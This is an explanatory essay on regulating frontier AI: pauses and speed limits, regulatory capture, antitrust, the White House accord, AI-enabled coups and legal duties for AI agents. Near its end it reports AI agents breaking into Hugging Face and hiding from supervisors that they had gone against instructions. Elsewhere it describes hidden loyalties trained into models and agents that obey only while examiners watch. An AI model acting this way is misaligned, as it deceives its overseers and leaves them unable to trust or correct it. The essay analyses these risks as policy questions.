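Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a model takes 120 days to build, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The first five generations would take about 233 days, and the total would never reach 240 however many followed. If work stopped for 60 days before each generation, the first five would take about 533 days, and every later one would take at least 60. In practice, people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the delay would be shorter. But a new model could contribute to its successor at most six times a year.

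The wait avoids many of the problems with perplexity because it does not require measuring intelligence, but it does require knowing which models count as new and which work counts as building a successor. Anthropic already applies a shorter wait to its own models and exempts safety research. A technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably could be both safety research and an improvement to the next product.

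Risk assessments are easier to get around. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a report an uncooperative company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's law and also keeps a policy of its own.

### Why not stop altogether?

Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

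The fear of authoritarian states is a reason against stopping alone, but not against a pause that every country joined and could verify. Two of Amodei's colleagues at Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, have called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a verifiable global pause. He also complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would find out that it wasn't.

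Amodei's best argument for slowing instead of stopping is that researchers could use the extra time to learn from current models. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. This argument supports a long pause on training better models almost as well as it supports a slowdown, at least until researchers have learned what they can from the models they have.

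### Those who want no new limit

President Trump refused to slow down on AI. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration has preferred agreements with companies. In June, he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. AI companies have also agreed to establish safety standards under a White House accord on superintelligence.

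The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to a legal speed limit because of who would enforce it. He argues that Amodei writes pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to shape the rules in their own favour. Neither objection shows that unlimited capability is safe. Both apply equally to the inspection of nuclear power stations, which few people want to abolish.

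Others think ordinary liability law is enough, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will be careful. That works for harms a company can afford, but Amodei estimates that AI agents taking over the internet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, more than most companies could pay. After a large enough catastrophe, there might also be no court to order payment.

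### What would people give up?

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year, so if a pause delayed a complete cure by one year, about 10 million more people would die of it.

The 10 million people who would die because of a one-year pause are one eight-hundredth of the world's population of about 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the pause would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points. A ban that delayed the cure by 40 years would have to reduce that chance by about 5 percentage points.

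These figures overstate the harm of both the pause and the ban, since researchers could keep looking for cures with existing models. They also assume that the delay would make AI safer, which it might not if nobody used the time well. Still, they show why people who agree about the benefits can disagree about a ban. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the Act, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Even a very long delay is justified if Scholz is right, but if Amodei is right, a permanent ban probably isn't, though a short pause might be.

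### Would other countries stop too?

When American states capped the size of companies, businesses moved to New Jersey. A national limit on AI could fail in the same way if development moved to China. According to Alberto, President Xi Jinping called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed the American side by its full length and China did not slow down, two to four waits would use up the lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because slower progress in America also slows Chinese companies as long as they depend on copying American models by training on their output, which Amodei wants to stop. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes and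 that the United States could protect it in other ways.

One of those ways is to restrict exports of the chips needed for training, which both Amodei and the Act's sponsors support. Chips are easier to control than money or legal charters because few companies can make the most advanced ones. But export controls can only slow a country that has decided to continue. A worldwide ban would need China's agreement and a way to check that neither side was cheating. The temptation to cheat would be greatest if superintelligence conferred a decisive advantage. A slowdown would require each government to give up less than a ban would.

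### Promises to pause

AI companies have promised before to stop if their models became too dangerous. Sanders's office quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind, and later promises from OpenAI and Meta. The companies could change these promises without outside approval. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

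Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company adopts responsible practices and its competitors copy them. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that the strategy therefore encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well, and he considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate".

The companies have recently delayed or withheld their own models for safety and security reasons. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. That month it also decided not to release the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after it did poorly in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Exame cites. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security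 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Outsiders have had trouble checking such promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let in independent evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has given them the same access as an employee, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. In September, before those arrangements began, the communication scholar Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially at a pace set by the leading company. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution.

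The voluntary delays have also been short. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, though its chief executive, Amodei, recommends that Congress require 60 to 90 days. Competition can explain the difference without any dishonesty. If Anthropic waits alone, it falls behind, and its rivals may build the dangerous system anyway. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei can support a longer delay in law than Anthropic has adopted voluntarily because the law would make its rivals wait too.

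## Would limits on AI spread power or concentrate it?

A law that makes every AI developer pause may protect whichever one is ahead when it takes effect. Critics therefore suspect that companies asking for limits are seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it should restrain. Defenders of limits reply that power over AI is concentrating even without them. Both sides also have to consider who would restrain a government that could decide which models may exist.

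### Costs that large firms can absorb

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen. He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A fixed cost stays the same however many customers a firm has. If compliance cost $12 million a year and a subscription cost $240 a year, any firm, large or small, would need the revenue from 50,000 subscriptions to cover it.

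| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 20 million | 200,000 |
| Revenue | $4.8 billion | $48 million |
| Compliance cost per subscriber | $0.60 | $60 |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.25% | 25% |

The large developer would hardly notice the cost, while the small one would have to raise its price by a quarter or absorb the loss. Sacks added that the costs are easiest to bear for a company whose product is a single family of models. If every model needed its own $1 million assessment, a laboratory with five models would pay $5 million, while a firm that had adapted a small model for each of 60 business clients would pay $60 million.

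The obvious reply is to exempt small firms. With a revenue threshold of $500 million, the small developer would pay nothing, and the burden would peak at 2.4 per cent of revenue for firms just above the threshold. Most of the small custom models that worry Sacks would also fall outside the framework that Anthropic published in June, because they take far less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. His argument is therefore weak against a rule with a high threshold, though it is strong against one that covers every model.

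Dangerous models can also qualify for exemptions, as the Birch example showed. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards are left. If legislators apply the limits to those models too, Sacks's argument is stronger.

Executives who sincerely fear AI can still gain from limits on it, so their sincerity does not settle the matter. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans closed their competitors. In September, Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that companies would not be put at a disadvantage for being careful, but a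 smaller competitor could read the same words as a threat.

### Does a slowdown preserve the ranking?

Some smaller AI developers expect a freeze or slowdown to concentrate power. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, said a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. His institute builds open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates, and he estimated that its model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few laboratories that already have the most computing power, money and access to customers.

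These companies compete with the leaders, so they also have an interest in the matter. Alvaro Bedoya is a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. He told NPR that when powerful companies lock up a market, smaller rivals can no longer compete on quality and must sell themselves to a leader or close.

"Freeze" was the critics' word. Amodei had written that pacing would not mean halting training, and the design of a limit makes a great difference to those behind. Suppose capability rises by 20 points a year, the leader is at 100 and a rival is six months behind at 90. Two years later, they would stand as follows:

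| Rule | Leader | Rival | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 140 | 130 | 6 months |
| Complete freeze | 100 | 90 | Never, while the freeze lasts |
| Half speed for everyone | 120 | 110 | 1 year |
| Half speed above 100 only | 120 | 115 | 6 months |
| Ceiling at 110 | 110 | 110 | None |

Bellamy is right about a freeze, but a ceiling has the opposite effect, because the leader stops when it reaches the ceiling and the rival catches up. A cap such as the one OpenAI proposed could therefore narrow the gap between developers. The example also assumes that everyone improves at the same pace. If the best models help developers build their successors faster, then without a limit the leader would pull further ahead each year, and a slowdown might be the only way to keep the others competitive.

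A ceiling on capability would not make AI companies equally powerful. The advantages Frosst lists would remain, and once nobody could offer a more capable model, developers would compete mostly on price and reach, where size helps.

### Who owns the computers?

AI may concentrate power even if legislators do nothing, because the most advanced models need so many chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 of the large computing clusters used for AI. Companies owned about 40 per cent of the clusters' total computing power in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell. About three-quarters of the capacity was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The largest cluster, owned by Musk's xAI, had 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion. The data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's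 capacity, so the shares are rough, and companies have built a great deal since.

AI research has shifted in the same way. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, the underlying methods began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of important models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

The danger may go well beyond high prices. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that intelligence brings such large gains in power, and AI is improving so quickly, that a company or government could seize power by surprise. If he is right, leaving AI unlimited would not ensure that power stays dispersed, because the race could end with a single winner. Any particular limit could still be the result of regulatory capture, and a badly designed one could add to the concentration that the cost of chips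 already causes.

Supporters of open models would instead spread power by having developers publish a model's parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. No company can then cut off a hospital or a small business from the model it relies on, and nobody has to pay a monopolist's price. This checks the power of the leading laboratories as long as open models remain almost as capable as theirs.

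But even when everyone has access to a model, how much they can use it depends on their computing power. A firm with 100,000 chips can run about a thousand times as many copies of an open model as a firm with 100 of the same chips. Anyone, including a terrorist, can also download an open model, and no one can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

A very large company may gain control of the places where people find open models. In September, the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, for $12.93 billion. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that the US Department of Justice is looking into the purchase. Ten civil society groups have also asked European authorities to investigate, because they fear that developers would come to depend on one company's chips instead of a few companies' models. Nvidia says the site will remain open to every kind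 of chip.

The deal also exposes a weakness in size thresholds. The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the firms each have EU turnover above €250 million. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million, so it falls below that level, according to Bologa, even though developers around the world depend on it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI in general. The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

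The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes them:

- Technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
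- An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so each company can choose its own. Trump suggested that about ten people would oversee the whole effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He did not say who they would be.

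The sentence in the accord that matters most for the question of capture says it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A newsletter article called *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories would then have written the rules and shown that they already complied, while competitors would still have to build the same organisation from nothing. The Chinese newspaper *China Daily* had made a similar complaint about Amodei's September plan, describing a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

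The worry is reasonable, but it concerns a law that nobody has written. Congress could exempt small firms or add duties that the signatories would dislike, such as government-assigned auditors. The accord's more immediate weakness is that it barely restrains anyone. It also depends on the president's goodwill. No statute defines the influence this gives him over companies, and he could be stricter with critics than with friends.

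### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Eleven days before the signing, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed a slowdown within hours of Amodei's call for one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four want to represent subscribers across the country, who they say will get less for their money.

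An agreement to improve a product more slowly looks like a restraint of trade that the Sherman Act forbids. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $4 billion this year on a better model. If they agree to wait a year, both keep their current customers and delay the spending, while subscribers go without the improvement. A judge would see the same conduct whether the companies waited because they feared AI or because they wanted to save money.

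Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement to limit competition. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because competitors may not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Only Congress can make that exception. The subscribers rely on the same principle, arguing that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

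The subscribers do not want companies to be reckless. They accept a company's right to slow down by itself, and they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But the complaint cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

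The subscribers may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Endorsing an essay is different from agreeing to do something, and American courts want evidence of a common commitment, beyond the fact that competitors acted alike. Altman's reply to Amodei could help either side. He wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which might mean joint restraint or only OpenAI's own safety work. Google's rapid Gemini 4 releases that autumn also make it harder to show that the subscribers were harmed.

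In October, the subscribers opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and take its part to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The judge's refusal did not settle whether the companies broke the law.

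In his September essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The president's signature on the accord is not a substitute for that waiver. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, and said that tacit approval by officials would not have protected them. The accord is legally safer than a pact to slow down, since it concerns audits and controls, but its regular meetings could cause trouble if the companies began to discuss release dates.

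Under competition law, therefore, the only reliable way for companies to slow down together is to ask for legislation. American courts protect their right to ask, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. Companies that ask for legislation to avoid being accused of running a cartel then face accusations of regulatory capture. This conflict is partly unavoidable, but a legislature can at least hear from smaller developers, the public and others whom a private agreement would leave out.

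### Who would limit the state?

Any law needs someone to enforce it, and governments can misuse AI as well. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, from inside either a government or a company. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials.
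2. Those others could refuse, and their refusal sometimes stopped a coup.
3. Advanced AI could do much of their work.
4. A few people could make such AI loyal to themselves, or keep the best systems for their own use.
5. So a few people could seize power without wide support.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could require military AI to put his orders above the law. An executive or engineer could train a secret loyalty into a model. That model might pass the loyalty on to models it helped to build, and the armed forces might then adopt those models without knowing about it. Or the leaders of one project could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

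LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes the American executive as constrained in large part by its own workforce, because soldiers and civil servants have values that differ from the president's. Amodei warns that a fully automated army of drones might carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would object to. A company loses the same safeguard when AI replaces staff who might refuse a criminal order, but a government has far more force.

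The third step of the argument is the least certain. Seizing a capital takes physical force, and holding a country takes some cooperation from millions of people, so software alone may not be enough until armies rely heavily on robots and drones. The fourth step could also be wrong. A soldier may obey because an officer threatens his family, but that threat wouldn't work on an AI system, and a well-trained one might refuse to take part in a coup more reliably than a person would.

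Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. But anyone who controls the training could remove the refusal, so they also propose other safeguards. Outside auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, and stronger security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Developers would share their most powerful capabilities with several independent bodies instead of reserving them for a few leaders. Governments would require military AI to obey the law and would avoid depending on a single supplier.

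A limit on AI capability could keep the most dangerous capabilities out of a conspirator's hands if it applied to everyone, including armies. If it exempted the military, it could make a coup easier, because the plotters would have the strongest AI and anyone resisting them would have weaker systems. Such exemptions are common. The Seveso rules, for example, exclude military sites. A single national project would be easier to inspect than five competing companies, but it would give its leaders the sole access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

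Some writers think companies are the greater worry. *Silicon Sovereigns* argues that AI is moving power away from governments, and that companies regularly outmatch government lawyers in court. It compares today's technology giants to the East India Company, which it says controlled half of world trade. Weakening governments is no protection either, because a weak state would have trouble restraining a company that planned a coup.

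LawAI suggests requiring the government to get Congress's consent for major uses of AI, much as a president needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officials. This would replace a check that automation removes. It would help little if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency and its members in Congress voted as their leader wished.

### Checks on a regulator

A power to block models differs from the power to build them. An agency with only a veto can stop a company from releasing a model, but has no model of its own to use against anyone. Still, if a few officials could decide which AI systems a country may have, they would hold a large share of the power in that domain. Amodei accepts this danger and wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic offers legislators several safeguards, which they can combine as they like:

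- **Court enforcement.** The agency has to sue before it can impose a remedy. If a catastrophe is imminent it can act provisionally, but the measure lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.
- **Narrow grounds.** The agency cannot act on its own assessment of risk. It needs one of four specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding by the company or its evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.
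- **Equal treatment.** The agency has to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer can ask a court for a quick review.

Together, these would stop the crudest abuses. An official would probably lose in court if they blocked one company's model because its chief executive had criticised the president, but approved an equally dangerous model from a friendlier company. In Pettit's terms, a veto that judges can reverse is much less like domination than one an official can use at will.

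The narrow grounds are less narrow than they seem, because they depend heavily on the evaluators. The same framework suggests that an agency could license and rate evaluators and assign them to developers at random. An agency that wanted to block a model could license only strict evaluators, or declare a lenient one unqualified. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to carry out evaluations itself. If the agency that evaluated a model could also sue to block it, the rule against acting on its own assessment would barely restrain it, so legislators would have to give the two jobs to separate bodies.

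Courts are also better at reversing officials' decisions than at stopping their threats. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $20 million a day, and a fast court case takes 60 days. Being blocked would cost the company $1.2 billion even if it won. If an official privately asked for a favour worth $100 million, perhaps special access for a government department, the company would save money by agreeing, and no judge would see the case. Letting a model stay on the market while the court decides would weaken the threat, but it would be the wrong rule for a model that really was dangerous.

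Stronger checks also help companies that deserve to lose. MetLife sued and escaped federal supervision without showing that it was harmless, and AI developers can afford equally good lawyers. Anthropic's provisional measures are a sensible compromise, since they let the agency act within hours in an emergency but require it to justify itself soon afterwards. Requiring officials to publish their demands to developers, with a short delay for security secrets, would also make private threats riskier. None of these checks would restrain a government that used powerful AI itself, so the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would still be needed.

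## Can one rule cover companies, people and machines?

Legislators have written separate rules for banks, online platforms and AI developers, and very few that limit the power of individuals. This may seem odd to anyone who thinks the danger lies in power itself. If a virus kills a million people, it makes no difference to the victims whether a company, a lone scientist or an AI system released it. The argument for treating all three alike goes as follows:

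1. A society may limit power when its holder could do great harm and nobody could check it.
2. Companies, people and AI systems can all have power of this sort.
3. The harm would be just as bad whichever of them did it.
4. So the same level of unchecked power should bring the same limit, whoever holds it.

The argument doesn't require an AI system to be a moral agent, because its purpose is to prevent harm, not to assign blame. It also explains why some loopholes seem unfair. If a law stopped a company from buying a million AI chips but let its founder buy them in his own name, the danger would be the same.

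One rule is hard to write because people and machines with the same capacity for harm can be under different restraints. An airline pilot could kill 300 people on one flight, far more than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in the state AI laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Airlines still let pilots fly because there is a second pilot in the cockpit and because pilots want to live. An AI system flying the same aircraft would have the same capacity for harm but would not be restrained by a wish to live. A threshold based only on capacity for harm does not account for such differences, but legislators have no number they could put in a statute for how unchecked a power is.

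### From an equal trigger to equal treatment

Even if power could be measured the same way in companies, people and AI systems, it would not quite follow that the same limit should apply to all three. The same amount of smoke sets off the alarm in a hospital and in a warehouse, but the fire brigade responds differently to each. Equal danger is a good reason to give them equal attention, but the same limit is justified only if it would also work about as well for each and impose about the same burden.

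| | Company | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights that stand in the way | Mostly those of its owners, staff and customers | Life, liberty, free speech, property and a fair trial | None of its own in law today, though its owner has property rights |
| Do sanctions deter? | Fines do if it can pay them, and its managers fear prison | Usually, if the person expects to get caught | Only if its training makes it avoid them |
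| Copying, division and shutdown | It can split into subsidiaries, and a court can dissolve it | Nobody can copy or divide a person, but the state can imprison one | Its owner can copy it quickly and switch it off, unless copies have spread |
| Ways to measure its power | Revenue, assets, market share, number of users | Wealth, votes in a company, computing power rented | Training compute, perplexity, tests of what it can do |

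The largest difference between companies, people and AI systems is in their rights. A legislature can cap what an AI system is able to do, but it could not rightly stop a gifted chemist from learning more chemistry. It can only restrict what she keeps in her laboratory. Proposals to limit people's power, such as a cap on wealth, therefore apply to what people control rather than to their abilities.

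Companies have weaker claims than people because the state creates them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and that courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. Dissolving a company may hurt its staff and customers, but it is not comparable to executing a person.

The biggest problem for an equal limit is copying. Suppose a law let every holder use up to 100 units of computing power. A person would count as one holder. A company could get around the limit by setting up three subsidiaries with 90 units each, unless the law added them together, as the state AI laws do with affiliates' revenue. An AI system could run as a thousand copies with 90 units each, or 90,000 in all. The law would have to add up all the copies that one person or company controls, and treat copies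 that nobody controls as a single holder.

Identical rules can also be too lenient on machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts that are harmless when people do them become harmful when AI systems do them with superhuman intellect, speed or scale. For example, large numbers of capable agents might learn to get around the safeguards that stop human traders from manipulating a market. Similarly, 100,000 agents ringing the town hall every morning with a question would stop anyone else from getting through, while one person doing so would be at worst a nuisance.

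### One prohibition with different penalties

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a single rule. Its ban would apply to any "person or entity", and only the consequences would vary. In their summary, Sanders and Casar propose the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which Gizmodo describes as forcible shutdown and legal dissolution. A person could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A new federal department would supervise the destruction of the AI system.

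These penalties suit each kind of holder, but only companies and people can break the rule. The AI system is the forbidden object, like illegally enriched uranium. This is sensible, since officials can destroy a dangerous machine without deciding whether it is guilty. But if a superintelligence builds a successor that nobody asked for, the department could destroy the successor and might have no one to punish for developing it.

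The threat to dissolve a company also becomes less believable as the company grows. If Alphabet broke the ban, dissolving it would eliminate the owner of Google's search engine and email service, which much of the world relies on. A judge might prefer to sell those businesses and close only the AI laboratory, but a company that expected this would have less to fear. Governments face the same problem with banks that are too big to fail. Imprisoning an executive avoids this problem because customers rarely depend on a particular executive.

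In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill with a similar structure. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would curb the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective, and of precursors to such AI. Offenders could face large fines or prison. Bills that individual members introduce without government support very rarely become law.

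### The same activity, the same rule

Another way to treat holders equally is to ignore who they are and regulate what they do. Financial regulators have long debated this idea, often under the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) call a rule activity-based if regulators set it by looking at one activity alone. One example is a rule that limits mortgages to 80 per cent of the home's value. Someone who buys a house for €300,000 can then borrow at most €240,000, whether the lender is a bank, a technology company or a fund run by software. A bank's capital requirement is entity-based, because regulators set it by looking at the risks of the bank's assets as a whole.

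Borio and his colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, think activity-based rules work better when the failure of an activity could itself cause a crisis and regulators can deal with that activity separately. They think entity-based rules work better when the danger comes from a combination of activities. For example, holding deposits that customers can withdraw at any time is safe enough on its own, and so is lending money for 25 years. But a bank that uses such deposits to fund such loans can collapse if too many customers withdraw at once.

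If the law requires laboratories to check every order for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous viruses, the check works equally well whether the customer is a company, a student or an AI agent. But an agent could also read published research, buy ordinary equipment and hire a technician. Each of these steps is lawful, but together they might amount to a plan for a weapon, and someone would notice only by looking at everything the agent was doing.

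Activity-based rules do not guarantee equal treatment either. Borio and colleagues argue that a rule meant to protect the whole financial system should be stricter for firms with a larger share of the activity. A technology company that handled half of a country's payments would then face tougher standards than a small competitor offering the same service. *Fintech regulation* (2021), an earlier paper from the same bank, argues that there is only limited scope for applying the same requirements to banks and technology companies, and favours more entity-based rules.

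A law can, however, regulate the scale of an activity without regard to who does it. If anyone who made more than 10,000 phone calls a day had to register, the rule would apply mostly to machines without mentioning them. It would deal with the calls to the town hall only if officials could tell that they all came from the same source.

### Who answers for what an agent does?

Legislators could also keep AI systems out of the law and make some person or company answer for everything the systems do. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, shows why this is complicated, using the example of a founder who gives a start-up's work to a team of AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. One agent copies material from websites, another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors. The agents may break the websites' terms, infringe a patent and mislead the investors, although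 the founder asked for none of this.

If the agents were employees, the company would usually be liable for wrongs they committed in the course of their work. But Kolt's earlier *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law, the judge-made law of Britain, America and elsewhere. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks the concept of agency stops being useful where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

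A legislature could settle this by making the user or the developer liable for whatever an agent does, but victims would still have to find out who that was. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, considers a test proposed by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI system gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To pass, the system might have to order goods, rent a warehouse and hire people. If it then failed to pay a supplier, the supplier might not know whom to sue.

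Hadfield therefore wants AI agents to be registered, much as a company registers an address where others can serve it with legal papers. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. If the agent broke the law, the government could use what she calls a form of "off-switch" by cancelling its registration, so that nobody could lawfully trade with it.

The switch works only on agents that need other people's cooperation. An agent that sells shoes needs a bank and a supplier, both of which can check the register, but an agent that breaks into computers can ignore it. Registration therefore works well for dealing with unpaid bills and broken contracts, but it is a poor defence against agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

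Naming a responsible person also does little for the victims if that person can't pay. If a student with $5,000 starts an agent that causes $50 million of damage, the victims will recover one cent for every $100 they lost. Compulsory insurance would help, and it would also give insurers a reason to find out what an agent does before covering it and to refuse the most dangerous ones.

### Duties for the AI itself

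O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents. At least where the stakes are high, they want the law to require agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these law-following AIs with "AI henchmen", which are also loyal but break the law for their users whenever they expect to get away with it. They argue that we should blame a stabbing on the person and not the knife, but that if a knife could tell that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

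One objection is that many crimes involve a mental state, such as intent, which an AI system may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts can't see into human minds either, and have to infer intent from evidence. For an AI agent, that evidence could include its user's instructions and the reasoning it wrote down before acting.

They also think that punishing someone afterwards will sometimes be too weak, because an agent's actions may be hard to detect, the company behind it may have too little money, and legal immunities protect governments from many lawsuits. In the riskiest settings, an agent would therefore have to pass a test of whether it follows the law before anyone could use it. Company law offers a precedent, since it does more than fine companies for their offences. Directors have a duty to watch for lawbreaking inside the company, and courts can bar people who break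 certain laws from running a company.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that AI models are trained rather than written as ordinary code, and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. This is only partly fair, since O'Keefe and colleagues expect an agent to read the law and reason about it, as a careful employee would, rather than have programmers write each law into the software. But the objection does apply to the test, because an agent might obey every law while its examiners watched and behave differently later.

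The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can understand a rule and still break it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked, and tried to hide it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that agents will not follow the law unless developers work hard to make them, and the incident suggests that this work is far from finished. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that even an agent that obeys the words of a law may defeat its purpose.

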